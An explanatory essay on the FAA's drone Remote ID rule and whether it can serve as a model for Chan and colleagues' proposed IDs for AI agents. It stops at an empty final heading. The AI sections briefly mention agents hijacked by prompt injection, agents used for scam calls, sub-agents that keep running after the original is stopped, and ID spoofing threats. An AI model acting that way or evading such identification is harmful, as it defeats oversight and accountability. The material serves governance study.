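# The FAA's drone Remote ID rule as a model for identifying AI agents

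## What the Remote ID rule requires and why

A person who sees a drone overhead usually cannot tell who is flying it, because the pilot may be out of sight and the registration number on the drone is too small to read from the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, created the Remote ID rule to address this. The rule requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position by radio throughout each flight. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal, and the authorities can trace the identifier to a registered owner. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2020) likens Remote ID to a "digital license plate."

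Much the same question now arises about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world to pursue goals with little human supervision. It might book travel, move money, or write and run software. The website or bank it deals with can see what the agent does but often can't see which person or company is behind it. Several researchers have proposed identifiers for agents that would serve a purpose similar to a drone's. How well Remote ID works as a model depends on its details, including a few compromises that the FAA did not plan on.

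### History and rationale

In December 2015, before the Remote ID rule, the government opened an online registry for small drones and required owners to mark each drone with a number. The number helps to find the drone's owner, but "normally only upon physical examination of the aircraft," according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019).

In 2016, section 2202 of the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act told the FAA to bring industry together to develop standards for identifying drone operators and owners remotely, and then to issue regulations or guidance based on them. A 2018 act confirmed that the FAA could apply such rules to hobbyists. The agency published its proposal on December 31, 2019, and received about 53,000 comments, a large share of them from recreational flyers. The final rule, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021),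 appeared on January 15 and created Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft; Delay* (2021) moved the effective date from March 16 to April 21. Drone makers had until September 16, 2022, to comply, and operators had until September 16, 2023. Because broadcast modules and approved flying sites were scarce at the time, the FAA used its discretion not to penalize operators who could not yet comply. That grace period ended on March 16, 2024.

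The FAA justified the rule on grounds of safety, national security and law enforcement. It wanted officials to be able to tell drones that follow the rules from drones that might pose a risk, and to find the pilot quickly enough to talk to them. The agency was also about to allow routine flights over people and at night, and it regarded identification as a condition for both.

Many commenters objected that only law-abiding pilots would broadcast. The FAA conceded that some bad actors would not, but replied that in many cases the risk comes from "careless or clueless" operators, whom an officer can find and educate. It added that a drone that fails to broadcast stands out, so police can turn their attention to it. However, a missing broadcast is informative only if nearly every legitimate drone is broadcasting, or if an observer can tell which ones have permission not to. This largely explains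 why the FAA turned down so many requests for exemptions.

### Who has to comply, and how

The operating rules in force in August 2026 apply to anyone flying a drone that is registered or required to be, according to *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). A drone weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less needs no registration, and therefore no Remote ID, if its owner flies it purely for recreation. Commercial pilots must register drones of any weight. The rule doesn't cover military drones, which are outside the registry, or flights that stay indoors or inside a netted enclosure, which don't count as using the national airspace. The FAA refused blanket exemptions for farming, education, local government and low-altitude flight.

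The simplest way to comply is to fly a drone with Remote ID built in, which the regulations call a "standard" Remote ID drone. It must broadcast from takeoff until shutdown. The FAA chose shutdown over landing to give police extra time to find the pilot.

An owner of an older or home-built drone can instead attach a broadcast module, an add-on transmitter, but the pilot must then be able to see the drone at all times. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, a hobbyist may move one module from drone to drone if each drone is listed in the owner's registered inventory with the module's serial number. Commercial pilots must register every device separately.

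A drone without Remote ID equipment may fly only in an FAA-Recognized Identification Area, or FRIA. Both the drone and its pilot must stay inside the boundaries, and the pilot must keep the drone in view. Community flying clubs and educational institutions can apply to the FAA to have a site recognized. A drone that has Remote ID must keep broadcasting inside a FRIA. The FAA defended fixed sites by arguing that other schemes would leave an observer unable to tell which drones should be transmitting. That argument does not account for small recreational drones under the weight threshold, which can legally fly almost anywhere without broadcasting and are not always easy to tell from heavier drones from the ground.

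The rule has a few narrower exceptions. The FAA can authorize flights without Remote ID for aeronautical research and, case by case, for things like drone light shows. The rule also exempts some large drones that fly under the general rules for aircraft and already transmit ADS-B Out, the signal crewed aircraft use to report their position. Other drones may not use ADS-B Out as a substitute, because the FAA feared that large numbers of them would overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on.

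Most of the technical work falls on manufacturers. They must build to a method the FAA has accepted, give each drone or module a serial number in a standard format, label it as compliant, and file a declaration of compliance listing the serial numbers. A built-in system must test itself before flight, and the drone must not be able to take off if the test fails. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts home-built drones, US government drones, drones of 0.55 pounds or less, and drones for aeronautical research only from these production duties, unless the maker designs the drone as a standard Remote ID model. A company that sells complete kits counts as a producer, but a hobbyist who assembles one does not.

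The pilot's duties are lighter. The pilot must fly equipment that appears on an accepted declaration, enter its serial number in the registration, leave the transmitter on, and land "as soon as practicable" if it stops working. The maker of a home-built drone may be exempt, but its pilot must still add a module or fly in a FRIA. Anyone who buys a new drone can comply almost automatically, which matters because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and comparatively few manufacturers.

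### What the drone broadcasts

The final rule and the eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* list the following message contents for the two kinds of equipment.

| Message element | Built-in Remote ID | Broadcast module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number |
| Drone's latitude and longitude | Yes | Yes |
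| Drone's altitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Latitude and longitude on the ground | Control station | Take-off location |
| Altitude on the ground | Control station | Take-off location |
| Time mark | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

The altitudes are geometric, measured by satellite positioning or a similar method rather than by air pressure. The equipment sends at least one message a second, with a position no more than a second old. Under test conditions, horizontal positions must be accurate to within 100 feet 95 percent of the time. The control station's altitude has a tighter limit of 15 feet, which is enough to distinguish a pilot on a roof from one on the street. The signal uses the unlicensed frequencies of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth so that ordinary phones can receive it, and the FAA forbids encrypting the required elements.

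The most important difference between the columns is the ground position reported. A license plate doesn't need to show where the driver is, because the driver is in the car, but a drone's pilot is somewhere else. Built-in equipment therefore reports the control station's location throughout the flight. A module can't do this because it is a separate box with no link to the controller, so it records the take-off location and repeats it until the flight ends. The FAA accepted the take-off location as a substitute because a pilot who must keep the drone in sight will probably not have gone far. If a pilot does launch from a park and walk away, the module keeps broadcasting the location in the park.

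A session ID is a temporary identifier that a drone with built-in equipment may broadcast in place of its serial number. It would keep strangers from linking a drone's flights, while the FAA could still match it to the serial number. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that session IDs would do much to shield companies from the public without shielding individuals from the government. The dispute has been mostly theoretical so far because the FAA had expected private internet services to issue session IDs, and it was left without an issuer when it dropped those services from the rule. In March 2025, the FAA still described session IDs as an option operators might have "in the future."

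### From the signal to a name

Drones do not broadcast their owners' names. The public can receive the message elements, but only the FAA and authorized government and law enforcement personnel can match an identifier to a person in the registry. The online registry for small drones shows the public only the registrant's country, state, city and postal code and the number of drones registered, not their serial numbers. The FAA will ordinarily release an owner's details to a member of the public only if that person provides the registration number, which drones do not transmit. The older aircraft registry, which also accepts drones, publishes names and street addresses.

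Suppose, to take an invented case, that a driver parked outside an airport sees a quadcopter hovering near the approach path.

1. The driver opens a phone app that reads Remote ID signals. It shows a serial number, a drone at 300 feet, and a control station in a supermarket parking lot half a mile away.
2. The driver looks for the serial number in the FAA's public registry data and finds nothing, because it is not there. The driver calls the airport police and reads out the number and the location.
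3. An officer goes to the parking lot to look for someone holding a controller. No one needs the registry for this step.
4. Meanwhile an authorized official looks up the serial number in the FAA's records. The registration that carries that number gives the owner's name.

The registration names the drone's owner, who may have lent it to somebody else, so the officer in the parking lot may learn more than the official who checks the database. If the drone had carried a module, the map would have shown the take-off point instead of the pilot's location. If it had used a session ID, the FAA would first have had to convert that into a serial number. If it had sent no signal, the police would have had only the driver's description and the lack of a signal, which might itself have been suspicious.

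Drone pilots disliked step 1. Many told the FAA that showing their location to everyone invited theft and assault, and some described confrontations with armed strangers. They asked for encryption that only officials could unlock. The FAA replied that interfering with an aircraft is already illegal, that emergency responders might need to reach a pilot immediately, and that distributing decryption keys would add cost and could require the internet connection the FAA was trying to avoid. The rule therefore keeps a pilot's identity private but makes their location public.

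### Why broadcast and not the internet

The 2019 proposal was more ambitious. Drones with standard equipment would have broadcast their data and also sent it over the internet, often through the pilot's phone, to private companies under contract with the FAA. Those companies would have kept the records for six months and passed information on where appropriate. A "limited" class of drone, designed to stay within 400 feet of its control station, would have used only the internet. Sending data over the internet was attractive because officials could have received it through existing mobile networks, without radio receivers on site.

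Commenters raised many objections to this requirement. Rural areas, often the safest places to fly, may have no coverage. Adding a drone to a data plan would cost $30 to $70 a month by several estimates. An attacker who flooded the companies' servers might ground drones across the country, and the companies would hold location histories. In early 2020 the FAA convened a group of prospective suppliers, who raised problems that the agency admitted it had not foreseen, including how to write technical specifications for exchanging data with drones that nobody had yet designed. The FAA dropped the requirement and replaced the limited class with the broadcast module. Its estimate of the rule's net cost over ten years fell from about $582 million to $227 million.

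Wing, a drone delivery company, thought the broadcast-only requirement was a mistake. In *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers*, it argued that delivery drones differ from airliners because they fly between particular businesses and homes, so someone who tracks them can infer who receives packages, from where, and when. A network system could identify a drone as it passes over without showing the public its full path, and could reserve the flight history for police with credentials and a reason to look. Wing asked the FAA to let operators choose either broadcast or network identification.

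The case for broadcast is that it works without internet access, doesn't depend on a central service that could fail, costs less, and lets anyone nearby read the signal without asking a company's permission. The ACLU opposed the network requirement partly on privacy grounds and considered broadcast sufficient for security and public awareness. Which method better protects privacy depends on whom one is worried about, because a broadcast reveals each flight to anyone in range, while a network gives a few companies, and perhaps through them the government, a record of every flight.

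Wing's worry is justified. The FAA itself accepted that private parties could build systems to collect and aggregate the broadcasts, though without names from its registry. Session IDs would only partly help, because a single flight from a pharmacy to a front door is revealing by itself. But someone collecting broadcasts needs receivers within range of the drones, whereas a network records everyone by default. Broadcast looks like the better choice for flights within the pilot's sight, which were the usual kind in 2021. The FAA chose broadcast only "for the time being" and let industry build networks voluntarily.

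### Where the rule stands in late 2026

Remote ID survived a court challenge and remains in force as a broadcast-only rule. It is less suited to flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight, where an officer who picks up the drone's broadcast on a phone may be many miles from the pilot. These flights have so far needed case-by-case permission, and the FAA said in 2021 that it would build on the broadcast rule as they developed.

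Part 108, which the FAA proposed on August 7, 2025, would make drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight routine. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to matter most for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. It would also require crewed aircraft that do not electronically broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions around airports and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA reopened public comment on those provisions in January 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since July 10, but Part 108 was still not final on December 3, 2026. Congress had set a deadline of December 7 for issuing it.

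## How well Remote ID has worked

For Remote ID to lead police to a pilot, the drone has to transmit, someone nearby has to receive the signal, that person has to be able to get the owner's details from the FAA, and the message has to be true. The evidence on each condition is patchy, but it is enough to show where the system works and where it doesn't.

### How many drones transmit

Nobody knows what share of drone flights carry a Remote ID signal. The closest official figures are for registrations, and come from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study by ASSURE, a university alliance that does research for the FAA. In mid-April 2025, thirteen months after the grace period ended, 50 percent of the drones registered under Part 107, the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flying, had Remote ID (207,665 of 415,095). Among recreational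 registrations, the share was 31 percent (139,166 of 456,169).

The share of flights with a signal is probably higher than this, because the registry likely includes drones that owners have broken, sold or stopped flying, as well as drones that fly only in FRIAs. But a registered serial number doesn't prove that the transmitter is on, and the figures leave out unregistered drones. Even with generous allowances for these gaps, the figures weaken the FAA's argument that a silent drone stands out, because many silent drones may belong to owners who haven't bought a module.

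About four-fifths of the equipped drones had Remote ID built in, and the rest used modules. Compliance seems to have come mainly from people buying new drones.

ASSURE also placed receivers near airports in Indiana and Florida and recorded 5,171 flights over about a year. Some drones flew above the general 400-foot ceiling, and activity was notably higher near airports and heliports. The receivers captured the track of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. ASSURE's follow-on project, *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)*, covered work through December 2025. It found that most flights were low, slow, short and close to the operator, but a significant share exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps of airspace around airports. Some of those pilots may have had separate permission, which a Remote ID message does not show.

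The FAA had very little data on drone traffic before Remote ID, so the broadcasts are already useful for studying it. Remote ID receivers can't detect drones that aren't broadcasting, so the data can't be used to count them.

### Who receives the signal

A Remote ID broadcast is recorded only if a receiver is in range. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied ASSURE's receivers, estimates their range at about 3 nautical miles in cities and suburbs and 7 in rural areas. Covering a large city would take several receivers, and the United States has no consolidated receiver network. Access restrictions and legal hurdles kept ASSURE's researchers from placing their own receivers at the large hub airports they most wanted to study. Most of the flights they recorded lasted less than 35 minutes, so an officer who isn't already nearby would have little time to arrive before the flight ends.

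The most thorough official review of these problems is *Drones* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between July 2022 and June 2024, GAO interviewed federal officials and representatives of 23 outside groups: five local law enforcement agencies, the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, Virginia's aviation department, and 16 companies, associations and other organizations with an interest in drones. GAO chose the groups for their range of views and warned against generalizing from them to all police or drone companies.

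The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was developing a Remote ID app for police, but wrote in its reply to GAO that "full benefits cannot be realized without an extensive Remote ID sensor infrastructure." Planning for this network of receivers was at an early stage, and DHS did not yet know whether the FAA, industry or DHS itself would build it.

Short range is also a problem for managing drone traffic. Companies that want to fly drones long distances need real-time data on other drones far beyond the range of a local radio signal, and several told GAO that broadcasts were too limited and unreliable for this. A commercial drone group said that companies had little interest in building the voluntary networks the FAA hoped for, because each drone would have to carry both systems. The extra weight would reduce its payload, and the broadcast equipment might interfere with its other functions.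 In May 2024 Congress told the FAA to determine whether alternatives such as network identification would meet the rule's intent.

### From the receiver to the registry

An officer who picks up a drone's signal can sometimes walk straight to the pilot, but if the pilot has left, the officer needs the registry, which was slow to use when GAO did its study. Police had to send the drone's identifier to an agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who looked up the owner and typically replied within 48 hours. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents for the whole country, and they also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air.

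All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that relying on these agents would significantly delay their response. One large city's police department was surprised not to get direct access to owners' details once the rule took effect. The FAA was also opening the database to roughly 6,000 safety inspectors and technicians, but they could not have given police answers in real time either.

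Many officers would not have known what to ask for. The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and said the FAA had sent them nothing on how to use it. The FAA had produced plenty of material on how police could start their own drone programs, but it had put off deciding what to tell them about Remote ID until after September 2023, when operators had to comply.

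GAO made four recommendations, and both agencies agreed with the ones addressed to them.

| Recommendation | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAA should develop resources to help tribal, state and local police use Remote ID | Closed as implemented |
| FAA should plan and schedule an interface that gives police registration data | Closed as implemented |
| DHS should plan and schedule its Remote ID app for police | Open |
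| FAA should identify a way to provide real-time, networked data on drones | Open |

The two closed recommendations reflect real progress, though perhaps less than "implemented" suggests. GAO closed the one on police resources after the FAA documented a briefing at a public safety conference in March 2026, where its staff demonstrated an app that shows officers the registration data of drones flying nearby. The briefing is weak evidence that a typical patrol officer has heard of the app. The new interface, DiSCVR, lets authorized users retrieve a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorization. DHS agencies can use it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access.

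DHS expected to finish its plan by April 2025, then by August 2025. GAO asked for an update in January 2026 and was still waiting for a reply. The FAA says the final version of Part 108 will settle the issue of networked data.

### Enforcement

The FAA has issued few penalties so far. It fined 18 drone operations for violations between 2023 and 2025, in amounts from $1,771 to $36,770, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The legal maximum is $75,000 per violation. These cases cover various drone offenses, so they don't show how many pilots the FAA penalized for failing to broadcast.

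In all 18 cases the pilot had no commercial certificate and had not registered the drone, so a search of the registry would not have named any of them. A broadcast might still have led an officer to the pilot, which suggests that the pilot's location may be more useful to police than the registry's link to a name.

The FAA has since become stricter. Following a June 2025 executive order, a bulletin of January 21, 2026 required legal action when a drone operation endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime, as the FAA (2026) explained in April. A missing Remote ID broadcast is not on that list by itself. The agency also launched a program to settle cases faster in time for the 2026 World Cup. Eligible first-time offenders can get a reduced fine or suspension if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal, according to the FAA. It's too early to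 say whether these changes have affected how people fly drones.

### Whether the message is true

The rule sets standards for how accurate a drone's reported position must be, but it does not require proof that the message came from that drone. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a receiver therefore cannot tell a true broadcast from a forged one. A forger could make an illegal flight look compliant, or make it seem that an innocent owner had flown somewhere forbidden. The industry's technical standard includes an optional digital signature, but observers need an internet connection to check it.

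Veara and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which relies on revealing secret keys after a delay:

1. Before the flight, the pilot's phone generates a chain of secret keys. Anyone who has one key can calculate the earlier ones, but not the later ones. The phone loads the keys onto the drone and sends a starting value, K₀, to a trusted online service.
2. During each short interval of the flight, the drone uses a fresh key to compute a code from its message, and broadcasts the message and code together. The key itself stays secret.
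3. In a later interval, the drone reveals the key. The receiver uses it to recompute the code and check that the two match. It also works back from the key to K₀ and asks the service whether that value belongs to this drone.

A forger can't produce the right code in time, because the key becomes public only after its interval has passed. In tests on a prototype, the method added half as much data to the broadcasts as digital signatures did, and cut signing time per message from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds. Signing speed matters because drones must broadcast every second. The main drawback is that the method needs a trusted online service, similar to the ones the FAA dropped from its rule in 2021.

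Authentication leaves another gap. A drone with a perfectly valid key can still sign a false position, as Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, observe. They suggest checking the claimed position against the strength of the radio signal, which fades with distance roughly as follows:

r = β − 10γ log₁₀(d) + noise

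Here r is the received power, d is the distance from drone to receiver, β depends mostly on how strongly the drone transmits, and γ is how quickly the signal fades. Both β and γ are unknown. But if the drone's claimed position is true, plotting the power measured at several receivers against the logarithm of their distances from that position should give points close to a straight line. If the position is false, the points tend to stray from the line.

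The team simulated six receivers in a ring around a protected site and a drone that misreported its position by 200 meters. With 20 seconds of data, the test detected the false position 67 percent of the time and wrongly flagged one in a thousand drones that reported their positions accurately. No test could have detected it more than 85 percent of the time without the values of β and γ. An older method, which estimates the drone's position and measures its distance from the reported one, detected the false position 1 percent of the time, even with ten times as many false alarms.

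Some false positions escaped reliable detection however far they were from the drone's true position. When the claimed position is very distant, it is almost equally far from every receiver, and the unknown β and γ can account for most of the mismatch. If drones also had to broadcast their transmitting power, the evidence in the worst case would be nine times stronger. These results come from simulations with idealized radio conditions, and the method needs several receivers around each site, which few places are likely to have.

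Forged positions could also endanger other drones that use Remote ID to avoid collisions. In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones that treat broadcast positions as unverified and use signal strength to estimate a false broadcaster's real location. These simulated drones had fewer near-collisions than drones that accepted every broadcast position as accurate.

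### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot, and RaceDayQuads, the drone shop he owns, asked a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to strike down the rule. They argued that Remote ID amounted to constant location tracking without a warrant, which violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. They cited Supreme Court decisions against police use of months of cell phone location records and of a GPS tracker hidden on a car. They also argued that the rule reached into private backyards, where a drone might fly low behind a fence. Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate when tied to real safety and security concerns. He also made several procedural complaints, including one about undisclosed meetings between the FAA and industry.

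The court rejected all of these claims in July 2022. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, Judge Pillard (2022) reasoned that people who fly drones outdoors, in plain view, generally can't expect the flight's location to stay private. Because Brennan wanted the whole rule thrown out, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every application, so raising a few troubling possibilities was not enough.

Pillard also explained how Remote ID differed from the tracking in the earlier cases. The rule requires people to install a transmitter but does not direct the police to monitor it. The signals are local and the flights are short. Recreational pilots flew an average of about 94 minutes a month, according to an FAA survey. The FAA had no plans to store the broadcasts. Only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, for aviation safety and security. Police could not get names for other purposes unless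 the FAA amended its published policy on sharing the records.

The FAA amended that policy a little over a year later. GAO reported that since September 2023 the FAA has been able to share owners' details with agencies investigating any violation of law within their jurisdiction. A national network of receivers would weaken the court's reasoning further, especially if it kept records, because the signals would no longer be only local. Changes like these would make Remote ID more useful to police, but also more like the tracking that Brennan feared.

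This doesn't make the rule unlawful, since drones still fly in public view and the court's main point stands. But the court expressly left pilots free to challenge particular uses of Remote ID, or to raise the Fourth Amendment if the FAA takes action against them. It also did not decide whether the government would need a warrant if some use counted as a search. A pilot whose flights the police had logged for months would have a much stronger case than Brennan did.

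The FAA gave manufacturers and pilots clear duties and deadlines, but it assigned nobody to install receivers, and police access to the registry lagged years behind the first broadcasts. The record so far supports a modest case for drone identification rules. They produce useful data on air traffic, and they can help an officer find a careless pilot when the drone is compliant and a receiver is nearby. There is little evidence yet that they help against people who intend harm, who can fly without a signal or send a false one.

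## How Chan and colleagues would identify AI agents

Missing and false identification are problems for AI agents as well as for drones. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has co-written three papers on these problems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out what outsiders would need to know about agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for an ID that agents could carry. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes the ID in a wider set of systems for holding people responsible for what their agents do. All three papers deal mainly with agents run by a deployer, which is an organization, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that operates an AI system and serves it to users.

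### Visibility and the agent card

By visibility, Chan and colleagues mean information about "where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used." They worry that agents can take several consequential actions before a person notices, and that an agent can start further agents, or sub-agents, which may keep running after someone stops the original. They consider three measures:

- **Agent identifiers** show that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one.
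- **Real-time monitoring** checks an agent's activity automatically as it happens. A deployer could use it to pause a large payment until the user approves.
- **Activity logs** record what goes into an agent and what comes out, so that investigators can work out later what went wrong.

Monitoring doesn't require logs. A messaging app can delete abusive messages automatically without keeping a copy of anyone's chats, and some business customers already insist that deployers store none of their data.

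Anyone designing an identifier has to decide which outputs will carry it. An image could have a watermark, and a request to a website could have an extra line in its header, the block of technical information sent with every request. Purchases probably need an identifier more than small talk does. The designer must also decide who can see the identifier. For a bank transfer, that might be the bank, the recipient, the company that supplies the payment software, or all of them. Finally, the designer must decide whether the identifier singles out one agent or only shows that an agent was involved. Knowing that an agent was involved is enough for someone who wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, but an investigator needs to know which agent it was.

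The identifier could come with an "agent card", which might describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. The card might also list the particular agent's goals, tools and permissions, along with its user, its developers and the company supplying its computing power. A regulator that heard an agent was running a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

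A complete card would be very intrusive, because the possible contents listed in the paper's appendix include any humans the agent has interacted with. Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of detail should depend on the activity's risk.

### Why each instance gets an ID

In *IDs for AI Systems*, an ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and "attributes," which are much like the contents of an agent card. The identifier refers to one running copy of an AI system, called an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session.

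Chan and colleagues chose to give IDs to instances because copies of the same system can behave very differently. A user may tell one instance to commit fraud, and an attacker may hijack another by planting instructions in a web page it reads (prompt injection). An ID for the whole system would not distinguish these instances from harmless ones. User accounts don't distinguish between one person's agents, and the access tokens that programs use to log in to a service can't help anyone follow an agent from one service to another.

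The proposed format is `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. In the invented example `assistant-4:7f3a92`, every instance of the system shares `assistant-4`, and only one instance has `7f3a92`. If the deployer replaces the underlying model, the system identifier changes.

A drone's serial number belongs to one physical object, but people can copy, split and merge instances, so the paper needs rules for each case:

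| What happens | What the deployer does with the ID |
|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved conversation | Keeps the old ID, because past incidents may still be relevant |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | Gives each branch its own ID, linked to the original |
| A user combines several instances into one | Issues a new ID, linked to those of the parts |
| An agent starts a sub-agent | Links the child's ID to the parent's |

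These links are easy to break. A user can paste the text of an old conversation into a new one, and the deployer will see what looks like an unrelated instance. The deployer could search for similar conversations from the same user, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive methods may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of the system's past incidents, and the links between parents and children. The list leaves out the user's name, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* covers separately under "identity binding", where someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. They stress that the name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when there is a legal need, much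 as the FAA keeps drone owners' names in its registry.

### Forged and borrowed IDs

A recipient who relies on an ID needs to know that it is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could interfere and suggest an existing technology to counter each.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Alters a genuine ID on its way to the recipient | TLS, the encryption that secures most web traffic |
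| ID spoofing | Invents an ID and attributes it to a real issuer | The issuer's digital signature, with a third party vouching for the issuer's key |
| Instance spoofing | Puts someone else's genuine ID on the attacker's own agent | A cryptographic tie between the ID and each output, as in C2PA, a standard for proving where media came from |

These defenses are a stronger starting point than Remote ID, which does not authenticate broadcasts. But they are illustrations, and the paper does not report tests of them. They also would not ensure that an ID's contents are accurate. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original system card, so a genuine ID could have led to an outdated document.

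The organization vouching for an agent may also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

The same paper gives a good reason to settle security before a standard spreads. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. The system that networks use to announce routes to each other had no way to verify the provider's announcement. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Adding authentication to Remote ID now would face a similar problem, because so many transmitters are already in use.

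### Tracing a scam call

Chan and colleagues illustrate the value of IDs with a hypothetical investigation:

1. A user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different deployers, and they place the calls through a telephone service.
2. Each sub-agent presents an ID that names its deployer and links to the original agent's ID. The telephone company saves the ID with its record of the call.
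3. Some victims complain to the telephone company, which notifies the police.
4. The police take the IDs to the deployers, and get a warrant if they need one to see the deployers' logs.
5. The links between IDs lead from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

Even without IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone company recorded them. Chan and colleagues therefore say only that IDs could save time in this case, "but not necessarily enable something that was otherwise impossible."

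That seems right, although the links could save the police a lot of work when an agent works through several deployers. Without them, the police would have to use each company's logs to piece together how the sub-agents are related. A bigger weakness is that the IDs only help if the scammer's agents carry them. A scammer could pick a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents without a deployer. The paper's answer is that the telephone company could refuse service to agents without an ID.

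### Who could require IDs

Governments could require some service providers, who run the websites, bank interfaces and other tools that agents use, to collect IDs. A bank might have to collect an agent's ID before allowing it to make a large transfer. Service providers could also choose to limit how many requests an agent without an ID can make. People, businesses and other agents could refuse to continue an interaction unless the agent provides an ID. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it.

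In 2024 service providers could also encourage agents to carry IDs by building a special interface that required one, because agents were bad at using ordinary web pages. This incentive is now much weaker. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven web-browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. An agent that can use the same page as a person has less need for a special interface. Chan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that encouraging agents to use separate channels might be time-sensitive for this reason.

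*IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited trials rather than a universal mandate, because IDs bring costs and privacy risks and nobody knows much about their wider effects. The trials would take place in settings where agents could have a large impact, for example by moving large sums of money or contacting people by phone, by message or through online job platforms. Agents without IDs should still be able to use the services during the trials, perhaps with lower limits. Remote ID, by comparison, is close to a universal mandate.

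### Objections and replies

An identifier by itself reveals nothing about the user, but the information around it, such as timestamps and incident reports, could help someone work out who the user is. Hackers could steal the deployer's records, or a government could demand them. Businesses could also track an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, which would reveal a lot about a person whose agent handles most of their affairs.

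Chan and colleagues reply that deployers should collect only as much information as the risk justifies. Regulators could work with totals or anonymized records where possible, and get identifiable records only if they show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. These limits are sensible, but they depend on future officials keeping to them, and the FAA later loosened its own limits on sharing drone owners' details.

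Identifiers could concentrate power among approved deployers. If banks and websites accept only those companies' agents, users will have to choose one of them, even if it keeps excessive logs or serves their language badly. To reduce this risk, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers for only a few high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Rules could apply to large businesses and exempt personal use. Another option is to accept unidentified agents but consider the missing safeguards when deciding whether their users are liable for harm.

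*IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that voluntary standards would miss many malicious users. It also raises a longer-term concern that agents with IDs may come to deal mostly with each other, which would put anyone whose agent has no ID at a severe disadvantage. It leaves open whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues propose a free, automated issuer inspired by Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites HTTPS certificates. Honest users could then get IDs without depending on a deployer. But an ID that anyone can get automatically would do little to show who is responsible for an agent, unless the issuer also verified identities.

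*Visibility into AI Agents* also suggests that cloud computing companies could notice customers running large numbers of agents and ask for proof that the agents carry identifiers. The paper acknowledges that this is dangerous because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would be close to monitoring much of society. Such monitoring would also miss a small operation on a home computer, which might be all a scammer needs.

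### The precedents they cite

None of the three papers mentions drones or Remote ID, even in the appendices or reference lists, but all three use other examples from aviation. *IDs for AI Systems* and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* both cite aircraft tail numbers, which link a particular plane to its maintenance and incident history. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites the federal rule on flight data and cockpit voice recorders as an example of keeping logs rather than of identification.

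The other precedents for IDs include HTTPS certificates, serial numbers on consumer products, business registration numbers and web addresses. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to license plates and vehicle registries, as the FAA does with Remote ID. The resemblance between their proposals and the drone rule appears to come from these older systems, so the papers are not evidence that Chan and colleagues consider Remote ID a good model.

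### What companies have built since

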